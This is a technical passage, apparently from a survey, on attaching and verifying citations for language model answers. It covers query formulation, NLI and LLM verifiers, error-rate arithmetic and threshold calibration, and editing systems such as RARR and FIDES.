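Gao, Yen and colleagues examined closed-book answers by hand to find out why POSTCITE did so badly. They found that the text was often correct but "not similar to any retrieved passages", which made it hard to match with a citation. Wikipedia may have contained support outside the 100 passages that POSTCITE searches.

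Suppose a model writes, "The sea is not known to have risen higher anywhere than it did in an Alaskan inlet in the late 1950s." The "Tsunami" passage supports most of this, because it describes the highest wave ever recorded, in Lituya Bay in 1958. But the sentence does not mention a wave, a landslide, Lituya Bay or 1958, so a retriever that matches words would find almost none in common with the passage.

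In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) measured how much wording affects retrieval. They gave two retrievers a question with its correct answer and had them pick out the supporting document from a set of 20. BM25, which matches words, found 98.5% of the supporting documents when the answer appeared in them word for word, but 68.3% when the answer was only "yes" or "no". Dragon, which compares vectors, found at least 99% in both cases.

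The two sets of questions differed in other ways, but the results suggest that unusual wording is mainly a problem for word matching. Vector retrievers may also handle it poorly in practice, because picking from 20 documents is much easier than searching 21 million passages.

### Pronouns in queries

A pronoun can make a search fail even when the corpus explicitly supports the claim. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about Mount Rainier, a volcano in Washington state. Its second sentence begins, "It is considered one of the most dangerous volcanoes in the world." If the system searches with this sentence alone, the query doesn't identify the volcano.

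In *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (2024), a method that adds missing context to sentences changed only 21 of 149, but BM25 retrieved better evidence for 17 of the 21 rewritten sentences. Missing context may be more common in language models' answers, where later sentences often refer back to a subject named in the first.

### What should the system search with?

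Gao, Dai and colleagues compared three kinds of query: the whole answer, each sentence of it, and questions that a language model had written about the answer. They used 150 answers from each of three datasets. One of these, QReCC, contains conversations in which the answers often use pronouns and refer to earlier turns.

In the table, "support" is the automatic attribution score before any editing. The combined score is calculated after the RARR system edits the answer to match the evidence. It is the harmonic mean of the new attribution score and the share of the original text that was kept.

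| Query | Support, Natural Questions | Combined, Natural Questions | Support, StrategyQA | Combined, StrategyQA | Support, QReCC | Combined, QReCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 45.4 | 63.8 | 39.4 | 46.4 | 19.7 | 34.0 |
| Each sentence | 49.1 | 67.8 | 43.7 | 61.2 | 19.0 | 32.6 |
| Generated questions | 45.6 | 68.1 | 37.6 | 60.0 | 18.8 | 43.1 |

The best query depends on whether the system will edit the answer. On QReCC, questions clearly had the best combined score, but all three kinds of query found about the same amount of support before editing. For a post-hoc system that doesn't change the wording, the support scores matter more than the combined score, and sentence queries had the best support scores on the other two datasets.

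Sentence queries have two weaknesses that are not visible in these scores. First, they work best when the model's sentences resemble text on the web. Many of PaLM's answers to Natural Questions read like Wikipedia, so Gao, Dai and colleagues repeated the test with Wikipedia excluded from the search results. The combined score fell from 67.8 to 60.3 for sentence queries and from 68.1 to 64.3 for questions. On StrategyQA, it fell by 4.5 points for sentences and 2.4 for questions. Questions may therefore be safer for a corpus whose style is very different from that of the model's answers, such as a company's internal documents.

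The second weakness is a form of confirmation bias. One answer said, "Georgia is called the Peach State, but California actually produces the most peaches." A search with this sentence returned an article that agreed about California. A search with the generated question, "Which state produces the most peaches?", returned a newer article saying South Carolina had overtaken California.

Gao, Dai and colleagues treat the first article as out of date. Whichever article is right, a query that contains an answer is more likely to return pages that repeat that answer. This raises the support score whether or not the claim is true, so some of the sentence queries' lead may come from finding pages that contain the same mistakes as the model's answer.

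Generated questions can miss claims. Gao, Dai and colleagues inspected 40 examples and found that the questions covered every aspect of the text in just over 80% of them. In the rest, the system did not search for at least one point. Yan and colleagues give an example from the Mount Rainier answer, where one generated question was about the mountain's height, which the answer did not mention. No question was about why the mountain is so dangerous, which the answer did explain.

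### When the NLI model rejects a good passage

A retrieved passage can support a claim too indirectly for an NLI model to accept it as evidence. Yan and colleagues compare two pieces of evidence for the claim that Tom Brady has the most Super Bowl rings. One reports that Brady has won seven Super Bowls, which a reader could combine with other knowledge to confirm the claim. The other states directly that he has more rings than any other player. An NLI model is more likely to accept the direct statement, so a search that finds such statements can also reduce losses at this stage.

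The invented acceptance rate of 0.85 may be much too high. The NLI model TRUE accepted only about a quarter of the post-hoc citations that experts in Malaviya and colleagues' study judged fully supportive. At a rate of 0.25, the share of true claims with a good source would fall to 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.16, and the NLI model would become the best stage to improve. The rate is probably higher for short passages, which fit entirely within TRUE's input.

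### When one passage is not enough

Some true claims end up without a source because their support is spread over several passages. Buchmann and Gurevych give the example of a question about when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A reader needs both to verify the answer. A system that can cite only one passage per claim can't fully support the answer, even when the retriever has found both.

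The retriever often doesn't find both documents. A query made from the question and the date closely matches the report of the coup, but the document about the capital mentions neither the coup nor the date. Buchmann and Gurevych tested this on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions each require two to four linked facts. From sets of 20 documents, the retriever BM25 found 48.7% of those needed and another, Dragon, found 70.4%, even though the query included the correct answer. Language models also have difficulty with linked facts, but the best one tested, GPT-5.2, cited 80.2% of the needed documents when it had all 20 in its prompt as it answered.

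*Post-Hoc Answer Attribution for Grounded and Trustworthy Long Document Comprehension* (Sancheti, Goswami and Srinivasan, 2024) studies how to choose several sources for one claim. In one of its datasets, built from AI search engine answers, answer sentences had an average of about 1.5 supporting source sentences. Some of these repeat the same information, and a 100-word passage can hold several sentences, so fewer claims will need more than one passage than this average suggests.

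Testing every combination of *N* source sentences would take 2ᴺ checks. Sancheti and colleagues avoid this by building up the evidence one sentence at a time:

1. Select the source sentence with the highest NLI score for the claim.
2. Find the sentence that would raise the score most when joined to those already selected.
3. Add it if the score rises by more than 0.3, then repeat step 2. Otherwise, stop.

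The same procedure could find both sources for claim 4 in the Lituya Bay answer, which says the wave reached 524 metres and was the first in the bay with sufficient data. The "Tsunami" passage alone scored 0.31. If adding the "Lituya Bay" passage raised the score to 0.9, the system would cite both.

Sancheti and colleagues combined this procedure with splitting each sentence into smaller facts. With up to four citations per sentence, the full system found 60% of the correct source sentences. It found 42% without splitting, 36% without the step-by-step selection, and 23% without either. MonoT5, which only ranks source sentences by relevance, found more of them (76%), but only 28% of its citations were correct, compared with 48% for the full system.

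### FIDES

Yan and colleagues combine several of these remedies in a system called FIDES. The steps that affect the search are:

1. A language model splits the answer into sentences and replaces pronouns with the names they stand for.
2. The model splits each sentence into sub-facts, each meant to contain a single fact.
3. The system searches Bing with each sub-fact and selects a snippet from the results in much the same way as RARR.
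4. It joins the evidence for all the sub-facts in a sentence and removes duplicates.

FIDES can also edit facts that conflict with the evidence, as RARR does. In the Mount Rainier answer, the sentence about danger makes two claims: that the volcano is one of the world's most dangerous, and that this is because it is close to heavily populated areas. FIDES searches for each claim separately, so it can combine one source for the danger with another for the reason.

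The table compares FIDES with three other methods on answers that GPT-3.5 wrote to 150 questions from each dataset. The scores are from before any editing. HotpotQA contains questions that require several linked facts.

| Query | Recall, Natural Questions | Precision, Natural Questions | Recall, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer together | 0.423 | 0.640 | 0.285 |
| Whole answer | 0.437 | 0.660 | 0.305 |
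| Generated questions (RARR) | 0.508 | 0.503 | 0.384 |
| Sub-facts (FIDES) | 0.665 | 0.756 | 0.608 |

Recall here is RARR's attribution score, and precision is the share of the retrieved text that supports at least one sentence. Neither is directly comparable with ALCE's measures. FIDES's recall was higher than RARR's by 0.157 on Natural Questions and 0.224 on HotpotQA. The larger gain on HotpotQA is consistent with splitting helping most when a sentence depends on several facts.

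FIDES may also have an advantage in the scoring, because TRUE appears to score FIDES's joined evidence as one text but RARR's snippets one at a time. Yan and colleagues removed or replaced parts of FIDES in turn to find out which ones mattered. The following recall scores were measured after editing, which had little effect on the full system's recall.

| Version of FIDES | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
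|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.681 | 0.617 |
| No instruction to replace pronouns | 0.666 | 0.602 |
| Whole sentences instead of sub-facts | 0.597 | 0.454 |
| Generated questions instead of sub-facts | 0.564 | 0.431 |

The version with generated questions also joined its evidence, so joining alone can't explain the full system's lead. Splitting sentences into sub-facts mattered much more than replacing pronouns, although the language model may have replaced some pronouns without being told to. Searching with statements found more support than searching with questions, as it did in RARR's test before editing. The recall score can't show whether some of that support came from pages that repeat the model's errors.

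Many answers still lacked full support. In a yes-or-no version of the test, TRUE classified 50% of FIDES's answers on Natural Questions and 20% on HotpotQA as supported by the evidence.

### How finely should a system split?

Splitting can remove context that a claim needs. If a system reduces half of claim 4 to "The wave was the first with sufficient data", the claim no longer names the bay, and the search may return pages about other tsunamis. *Molecular Facts* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between keeping a claim minimal and giving it enough context to stand alone. Expanding the claim to "The 1958 wave, which a landslide caused, was the first in Lituya Bay with sufficient data" restores the context but adds the cause, a second fact that needs support.

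The splitting model can also make mistakes. Sancheti and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes split simple sentences unnecessarily or made up facts. The system may find no source for a made-up fact even though the original sentence has one.

Each extra claim requires more searching and more NLI checks. In one set-up in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), a system writes five queries per claim and keeps the top three results for each, so every extra claim can add 15 results.

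Splitting too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that systems which treated a complex statement as a single unit tended to accept it on partial evidence. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) tests claims at six levels of detail and trains a model to decide how far to split them.

The benefit of splitting a claim also depends on whether each piece has its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators selected evidence for each smaller claim from news articles. A language model then judged whether each rumour was true. Splitting improved its judgements significantly only when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. When the prompt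 instead repeated the evidence for the whole rumour after each smaller claim, splitting didn't help and often made the results worse.

Akhter and colleagues argue that this explains why earlier studies disagreed about splitting. They also found that splitting could do harm when the verdicts on the small claims were unreliable, though leaving a claim undecided did less harm than getting it wrong. They tested judging whether claims are true, not attaching citations, but their results support designs like FIDES, which searches separately for each sub-fact. Splitting is less likely to help a system that retrieves passages once for the question and reuses them for every claim.

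## Why are passages attached that do not support the claim?

A post-hoc system attaches a passage that does not support the claim either because it never checks whether the passage does or because the check gives the wrong answer. The model that does the checking, called a verifier, can be a natural language inference (NLI) model or a general-purpose language model.

### Citing the most similar passage

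POSTCITE has no verifier, so it cites the most similar passage even when that passage contradicts the claim, as it did for the earthquake's magnitude in the Lituya Bay answer.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows why shared vocabulary is a poor sign of support. It uses SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims that people have labelled as supported or refuted by particular passages. On a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words), the overlap with the claim was 0.064 for supporting passages and 0.055 for refuting ones. A retriever that matches words would rank the two almost equally. AttrScore-3B, a verifier with 3 billion parameters, separated them better, with average scores of 0.83 for supporting passages and 0.50 for refuting ones.

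### Mistakes by the verifier

One common mistake is to treat partial support as full support. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a claim that a man "was once an important member of the Party but became a traitor". In the evidence, he is apparently a Party leader who fell out of favour with the regime. GPT-3.5 accepted this as support for the claim, although falling out of favour does not make someone a traitor.

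Li and colleagues examined 321 of GPT-3.5's errors and attributed 66% to missed details or faulty inference. Among the errors of this kind in which the model accepted bad evidence, it overlooked part of the claim in 43% and drew an unjustified conclusion in 41%.

Rejecting all partial support is a poor solution, because verifiers also use that label too often. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) presents a tool that checks whether the papers cited in a manuscript support the sentences that cite them. It gives one of four verdicts, including "partially supported". On a dataset of biomedical citations, its accuracy was 72% when "partially supported" counted as support and 32% when it counted as insufficient evidence. The tool must therefore have given at least 40% of the citations a partial verdict, and human annotators had usually judged those citations to be supported.

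Verifiers can also miss a wrong number, a wrong date or a negation. Three false claims about the 524-metre wave of 1958, all contradicted by the "Tsunami" passage, show how small the differences can be:

- **Number:** The highest wave ever recorded reached 254 metres.
- **Date:** A landslide in Lituya Bay caused the highest wave ever recorded in 1985.
- **Negation:** The 1958 wave in Lituya Bay was not the highest ever recorded.

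*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that even GPT-4 often failed when the evidence contradicted the claim, usually by accepting the claim. Newer models do much better. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) inserted 19 kinds of error into a long report with citations. One altered claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum, while the cited textbook defines it as infinite. Eight language models rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations, such as mixtures of true and false details, and nearly 100% of the negations.

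A simple rule that compares numbers is an unreliable safeguard. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, included one in a verification system that their company sells. The rule caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones. A supported claim can contain a number that its source does not, such as George Harrison's age when the source gives only the two dates needed to calculate it.

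Long passages can also cause errors, because developers usually train NLI models on pairs of sentences, and a long article is unlike most of that training data. Hobbs and Hinson found that other kinds of verifier also have trouble with length. They tested verifiers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets with human labels, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. Guessing scores 50%. One commercial model scored 80.2% on documents under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 words or more, although the mix of datasets also differed between the two groups.

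The hardest cases included news articles paired with summaries of several sentences. A summary could be correct except for one detail, such as swapping two sides. Two commercial models that judged each summary as a whole caught only 37% and 33% of the unsupported summaries, while GauntletScore, which also checks the parts separately, caught 58%. With only 57 unsupported summaries, these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that splitting claims can prevent wrong citations as well as help find missing ones.

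### The best of many passages

Even a verifier that rarely makes mistakes can produce many wrong citations if it checks many passages for each claim. Let *p* be the probability that it wrongly accepts an unsupportive passage. It correctly rejects one such passage with probability 1 − *p*. If its errors are independent, it rejects all *k* passages with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Therefore:

probability of at least one wrong acceptance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

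With *p* = 3%, the results are:

| Unsupportive passages checked | Probability of accepting at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 100 | 95% |

A system that cites the highest-scoring passage above a threshold will attach a wrong citation to an unsupported claim whenever any passage scores above that threshold. The same problem arises if the system splits a long passage into short pieces and keeps the best score, because each piece is another chance for a mistakenly high score.

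An error rate of 3% is realistic for a strict verifier. Goo and colleagues measured that rate for a DeBERTa NLI model on SciFact, but other tests give much higher rates. Li and colleagues found that the NLI model TRUE wrongly accepted about 16% of the unsupportive passages from Bohnet and colleagues' short-answer data and about 36% of those from *EXPERTQA*. At 16%, a verifier checking five unsupportive passages would wrongly accept at least one more than half the time if the errors were independent. Some of these apparent errors may be problems with the labels, since the annotators could sometimes see more of the source than the verifier was given.

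In practice, a verifier's errors are correlated. The passages retrieved for a claim often come from the same article or repeat the same information, so a verifier that misreads one is likely to misread the others. Some claims are also easier to accept wrongly than others. A vague claim, for example, may seem to fit almost any passage on its subject.

Correlated errors make the formula overestimate the chance of a wrong acceptance when *k* is large. Suppose the verifier never makes a mistake on 90% of claims but wrongly accepts 30% of passages for the other 10%. Its average error rate is still 3%. The probability of at least one wrong acceptance is now 8% with five passages, and it can't exceed 10% however many passages the system checks.

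But correlation also makes errors harder to catch with a second passage. If errors were independent, the verifier would wrongly accept both of two given passages 0.09% of the time. In the example with correlated errors, it does so 0.9% of the time, ten times as often.

The passages a retriever selects are also harder to judge than random ones. Goo and colleagues tested AttrScore-3B on unrelated passages from the same paper as the correct one, and it gave them an average score of 0.20. Its average score for unsupported claims in SciFact, where the passage is on the right topic, was 0.50. A threshold that caught 90% of the unrelated passages caught only 37% of the on-topic ones. An error rate measured on unrelated passages could therefore be far too low for a post-hoc system.

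A system can combine scores from several sentences instead of relying on the single best score. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* reports a macro-F1 of 0.72 when an NLI model's scores for five sentences were weighted by relevance and added up, and 0.65 when only the highest scores for support and contradiction were used. Every claim in this test had evidence for or against it, so the result may not apply to claims without any.

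### What share of citations is wrong?

The share of wrong citations depends on how many claims have no support in the corpus, as well as on the verifier. Suppose a system checks 1,000 claims, half of which have no support. It retrieves five passages for each claim, and the verifier wrongly accepts at least one for 14% of the unsupported claims, producing 70 wrong citations. The system also finds and accepts a supporting passage for 70% of the other 500 claims, producing 350 correct citations. Then 70 of the 420 citations, or 17%, are wrong.

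In general, let *u* be the share of claims without support, *f* the probability that such a claim gets a citation, and *r* the probability that a claim with support gets a correct one. Then:

share of citations that are wrong = *uf* / (*uf* + (1 − *u*)*r*)

This assumes that a claim with support never gets a wrong citation, which is optimistic. The system is the same throughout the table, and only the share of claims without support changes.

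| Claims without support | Correct citations | Wrong citations | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 630 | 14 | 2% |
| 50% | 350 | 70 | 17% |
| 80% | 140 | 112 | 44% |

A more knowledgeable model can therefore improve citation precision as well as recall, without any change to the retriever or verifier.

### Raising the threshold

Results from Goo and colleagues suggest roughly how many correct citations a higher threshold loses for each wrong one it removes. They tested five verifiers on 208 claim-passage pairs from SciFact. The three that produced graded scores ranked supported pairs above unsupported ones about equally well, so they differed mostly in strictness. Switching from a lenient verifier to a strict one is therefore similar to raising the threshold on a single verifier.

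The next table applies their error rates to 1,000 claims, half of which have support. It assumes that the system checks one passage per claim and always retrieves a supporting passage if one exists. OpenScholar answers questions from scientific papers, and RAGAS is a toolkit for evaluating answers generated from retrieved text.

| Verifier | Supported pairs accepted | Unsupported pairs rejected | Correct citations | Wrong citations | Precision | Recall |
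|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% | 450 | 230 | 66% | 45% |
| OpenScholar's citation checker | 50% | 92% | 250 | 40 | 86% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 230 | 40 | 85% | 23% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% | 150 | 20 | 88% | 15% |
| DeBERTa NLI | 25% | 97% | 125 | 15 | 89% | 12.5% |

Recall here cannot exceed 50%. The first increase in strictness, from AttrScore-3B to OpenScholar's checker, removes 190 wrong citations but also 200 correct ones. Later increases remove far fewer wrong citations for each correct one lost. Going from GPT-4o to the DeBERTa model removes 25 more wrong citations and 105 more correct ones.

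Changing a language model's instructions can have a similar effect to changing a threshold. Li and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to be stricter and check every detail of a claim. This improved its overall accuracy only slightly and mainly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

The right threshold also depends on the number of passages checked. To keep the probability of a wrong citation at 3% per unsupported claim, a system that checks five passages needs an error rate of about 0.6% per passage if the errors are independent. With 100 passages, it needs about 0.03%. A threshold chosen by testing single passages will therefore be too low for a system that keeps the highest-scoring of many.

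Goo and colleagues describe a way to set the threshold from data, called split conformal calibration. Suppose people have labelled 99 citations as unsupported, and the designer wants to catch at least 90% of such citations. The steps are:

1. Score all 99 citations with the verifier and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Set the threshold at the 90th score.
3. Reject any new citation that scores at or below it.

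A new unsupported citation's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions relative to the 99 known scores, so the probability of catching it is at least 90%. This holds however the scores are distributed, as long as the new citations are of the same kind as the labelled ones. When they aren't, the probability can drop, as it did from 90% to 37% on harder passages.

The designer of a post-hoc attribution system could calibrate the threshold on the highest score among the passages retrieved for each unsupported claim. This would account for both the number of passages and the correlation between errors.

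### NLI models and language models as verifiers

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* tested a DeBERTa NLI model and three small language models on the same retrieved sentences. The error that matters most for citation precision is finding support in insufficient evidence. The NLI model made this error on 447 of 1,025 claims, compared with 179 for Mistral 7B, 65 for Llama 3.1 8B and 35 for Qwen3 8B.

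These figures exaggerate the NLI model's weakness because the formula that combined its scores ignored neutral ones. In most of its errors on these claims, more than 90% of the weighted probability was neutral. A system that required a high entailment score would have rejected those passages. On the SciFact claims, which all had evidence for or against them, the NLI model's accuracy was 74%, within the language models' range of 70% to 78%.

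The researchers also tried accepting a claim only if the NLI model and a language model agreed. In this table, precision is the share of claims labelled supported that really were, and recall is the share of supported claims that received that label.

| Language model | Precision alone | Recall alone | Precision with agreement | Recall with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
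| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

The second check improved precision for the two more lenient language models, but its only effect on Qwen3 was to lose correct verdicts. Mistral with the NLI model did worse than Llama alone on both measures, so choosing a better verifier helped more than adding a second one.

Language models may also benefit from having more context. Xing and colleagues found that language models' judgements of citations matched people's much better than did those of two NLI models, DeBERTa and TRUE. The language models received the whole text, while the NLI models received each sentence by itself. However, when Li and colleagues added the question and the full answer to GPT-3.5's prompt, its accuracy did not improve. The model sometimes rejected good evidence because the claim did not answer the question.

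Larger language models aren't necessarily better verifiers. Leung and colleagues tested eight models, which differed up to 49-fold in cost, on 624 pairs of claims and citations. The pairs all came from one report covering 25 topics, and people reviewed every label. F1 scores for recognising factual support ranged from 0.65 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence intervals all overlapped. The benchmark did not include an NLI model.

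Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem was that the models rejected good citations. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% of them and GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18%. But only 18.4% of the pairs had good citations, so wrong acceptances mattered too. The published scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 94 good citations and 71 bad ones, so 43% of those it accepted were bad. By the same calculation, GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 61 good citations and 12 bad ones, so 16% were bad. GPT-5.4-mini, the more lenient model, would be a poor choice for a post-hoc system whose answers contain many unsupported claims.

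Later tests also found the small *MiniCheck* models competitive with much larger general-purpose ones. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) measured an accuracy of 83.1% for the 770-million-parameter version and 84.3% for GPT-4o on about 3,000 claims from biographies. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), a version of MiniCheck scored higher than OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on five of LLM-AggreFact's 11 datasets, lower on five, and the same on one.

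Progress on LLM-AggreFact has since been modest. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports an average balanced accuracy of 77.4% for a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model. Hobbs and Hinson report that by November 2026 the best score on the public leaderboard was 79.5%, by nimble-v4-max, a 27-billion-parameter model from Bespoke Labs. GauntletScore, which combines three models, also scored 79.5%. On *EXPERTQA*, the leading systems all scored about 60%, not far above guessing.

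Verifiers with similar overall accuracy can produce different proportions of wrong citations. On a sample of 2,992 claims, one of GauntletScore's specialised models had a balanced accuracy of 78.7%, and its general-purpose language model had 79.6%. The specialised model accepted 90% of supported claims and 32% of unsupported ones, while the language model accepted 80% and 21%. If half the claims had no support, about 26% of the specialised model's citations would be wrong, compared with 20% of the language model's.

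Specialised verifiers may do worse on unfamiliar material. In *FISCAL* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model identified only 58% of supported financial claims, with 80% precision. Training on similar claims raised these figures to 85% and 88%. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that its own verifier was 83.4% accurate on long research reports written by AI systems, 24.9 percentage points above the best traditional fact-checker.

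Most of these tests supply the evidence, but a post-hoc system has to find it. Mocan and colleagues compared the two situations on 100 citations from biomedical papers. The models were 59% to 73% accurate when given passages that human annotators had selected, and 47% to 64% accurate when given the top three passages from the tool's own search. Every model did worse with the search results, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The best one, GPT-5.6-terra, fell from 73% to 64%, about what the much weaker GPT-5.4-nano achieved with the annotators' passages.

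## Can unsupported claims be repaired by rewriting the answer?

Rewriting can repair many unsupported claims. In two tests from 2026, it corrected about two-thirds of the false claims. It also damaged some correct ones, often because the verifier had flagged them by mistake.

### What can a system do with an unsupported claim?

Claim 3 of the Lituya Bay answer gives the earthquake's magnitude as 6.8, while the corpus gives 7.8. Suppose the system has found support for the other three claims, using two citations for claim 4. It then has six options for claim 3:

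| Action | What the reader sees | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it uncited | "The magnitude was 6.8", with no source | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| Flag it | "The magnitude was 6.8", with a warning | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| Delete it | Nothing about the magnitude | 3/3 | 4/4 |
| Make it less specific | "The magnitude was above 6", with a source | 4/4 | 5/5 |
| Edit it to match the evidence | "The magnitude was 7.8", with a source | 4/4 | 5/5 |
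| Write the passage again | A new text | Depends on the text | Depends on the text |

Deleting unsupported claims raises recall, although the reader learns nothing new. The two measures also give "above 6" the same score as the much more informative "7.8". A system can therefore score well by making its answers short and vague.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, found that strict deletion left most questions unanswered. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered 60 questions from the Natural Questions dataset using retrieved passages, and the system deleted claims with low relevance scores. Without deletion, 65% of the answers were fully supported. At the strictest setting, 89% of the remaining answers were fully supported, but only 17% of the questions still had an answer. The relevance scores were based on similarity, so a filter based on entailment might have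 removed fewer good claims.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared deletion with two kinds of replacement on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. The rewriting version used source text or deletion when a rewrite failed its checks. The models wrote these answers from documents, so the results may differ for closed-book answers.

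| Repair | Answers judged to contain unsupported content | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 100% |
| Delete the claim | 54% | 62% |
| Replace it with source text | 62% | 72% |
| Rewrite it | 65% | 79% |

One claim was that a woman had been arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported only the possible 15-year sentence. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it kept the supported one. Replacing a claim with source text sometimes failed badly, as when the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence about its menu.

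The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the percentages. Two other language models that judged the answers produced the same ranking, but the model that produced these percentages found unsupported content in 74% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean.

Making a claim less specific can keep more information than deleting it. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example of a Google chatbot that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Without the words "very first", the claim would have been true. The paper's method generates several versions of a doubtful claim, each vaguer than the last, and keeps the most specific one that the model is confident about. On a measure that combines the error rate with the amount of information kept, it improved on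 deletion by up to 36%. A post-hoc system could instead keep the most specific version that a passage entails.

### How RARR edits an answer

RARR, the system that Gao, Dai and colleagues built, tries to correct a claim while changing as little of the answer as possible. The prompt that teaches PaLM the task includes the text about the nasal cycle, which states that the nostrils switch about every 45 minutes during sleep. The procedure is:

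1. PaLM writes questions about the answer, and the system finds a snippet of web text for each. One question asks how often the nostrils switch.
2. PaLM reads the answer, one question and its snippet. It states what each text implies and decides whether they agree. Here the answer implies 45 minutes and the snippet gives an average of about two hours.
3. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the words to change and writes a new version. It changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours" and leaves the other sentences alone. The system rejects edits that change more than 50 characters or more than half the text's original length.
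4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 for the other questions, each time starting from the latest version.
5. It selects up to five snippets to show the reader as an attribution report.

For the last step, the system tries every possible set *A* of up to five snippets and picks the one with the highest coverage:

coverage(*A*) = sum over questions *q* of the maximum over snippets *e* in *A* of relevance(*q*, *e*)

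This formula rewards relevance, so it does not guarantee that the chosen snippets support the final text. The nasal-cycle example has a similar weakness. The edited sentence is still about sleep, but the snippet gives an overall average and does not mention sleep, so a strict judge could reject the corrected claim.

The agreement check in step 2 prevents unnecessary edits. Without it, RARR changed a claim that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. It replaced the currents with ships' ballast water because the snippet described ballast water as a major route for invasive marine species in general. On answers to Natural Questions, removing the check lowered the automatic attribution score from 54.9 to 50.6 and the share of the text that RARR preserved from 89.6% to 82.6%.

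### Measuring what an edit preserves

An editor could get a perfect attribution score by replacing the answer with any retrieved document, since a document always supports itself. Gao, Dai and colleagues therefore also measure preservation. Let *x* be the original text and *y* the edited one:

text kept = max(1 − edit distance(*x*, *y*) / length of *x*, 0)

preservation = text kept × intent

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns *x* into *y*. Intent is 1 if human judges find that the edit completely preserves the original's purpose, and 0 otherwise. Changing "45 minutes" to "2 hours" takes seven character changes in a text of 170 characters, so the edit keeps 96% of the text.

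The combined score is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation, so it is low if either is low. Replacing an answer with an unrelated document would give 100% attribution, zero preservation and a combined score of zero.

### Results with human graders

Gao, Dai and colleagues compared RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor from Thorne and Vlachos's *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (2021). EFEC is a T5 model trained on fact-checking data to rewrite single claims so that evidence supports them better. Both editors received the evidence that RARR had found, so the differences in their results come from the editing.

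The test used 150 answers of each type. PaLM wrote the factual answers and the reasoning, and LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, wrote the dialogue replies. Attribution is the percentage of sentences that human judges rated as fully supported.

| Measure | Factual answers (Natural Questions) | Reasoning (StrategyQA) | Dialogue (QReCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution before editing | 35.4 | 24.5 | 13.2 |
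| Attribution after RARR | 43.4 | 31.5 | 28.3 |
| Attribution after EFEC | 48.3 | 51.7 | 48.7 |
| Intent kept by RARR | 90.0 | 92.6 | 95.6 |
| Intent kept by EFEC | 16.0 | 6.0 | 39.7 |
| Combined score, RARR | 57.0 | 45.9 | 41.5 |
| Combined score, EFEC | 17.1 | 7.1 | 31.9 |

EFEC achieved higher attribution than RARR on all three types, largely by cutting the text. One answer named the judge who headed an Indian pay commission and stated that the commission was created in 2014 and reported in 2016. EFEC reduced this to one sentence about the commission's creation in 2014. RARR corrected the reporting date to 2015 and kept everything else. EFEC's training data contained only single sentences, and Gao, Dai and colleagues expect it would do much better if trained on longer examples.

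RARR's gains were modest, and more than half the sentences in the factual answers still lacked full support after editing. To see how much better an editor could do, the researchers edited 30 of these answers by hand until the evidence fully supported them. The hand-edited answers scored 88% on preservation, for a combined score of 93.6, so full attribution did not require replacing most of the text.

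Improving the search may help more than improving the editing. Gao, Dai and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from the search. Yan and colleagues found that editing raised recall on Natural Questions by only 0.016 for FIDES but by 0.048 for RARR, whose search had found less.

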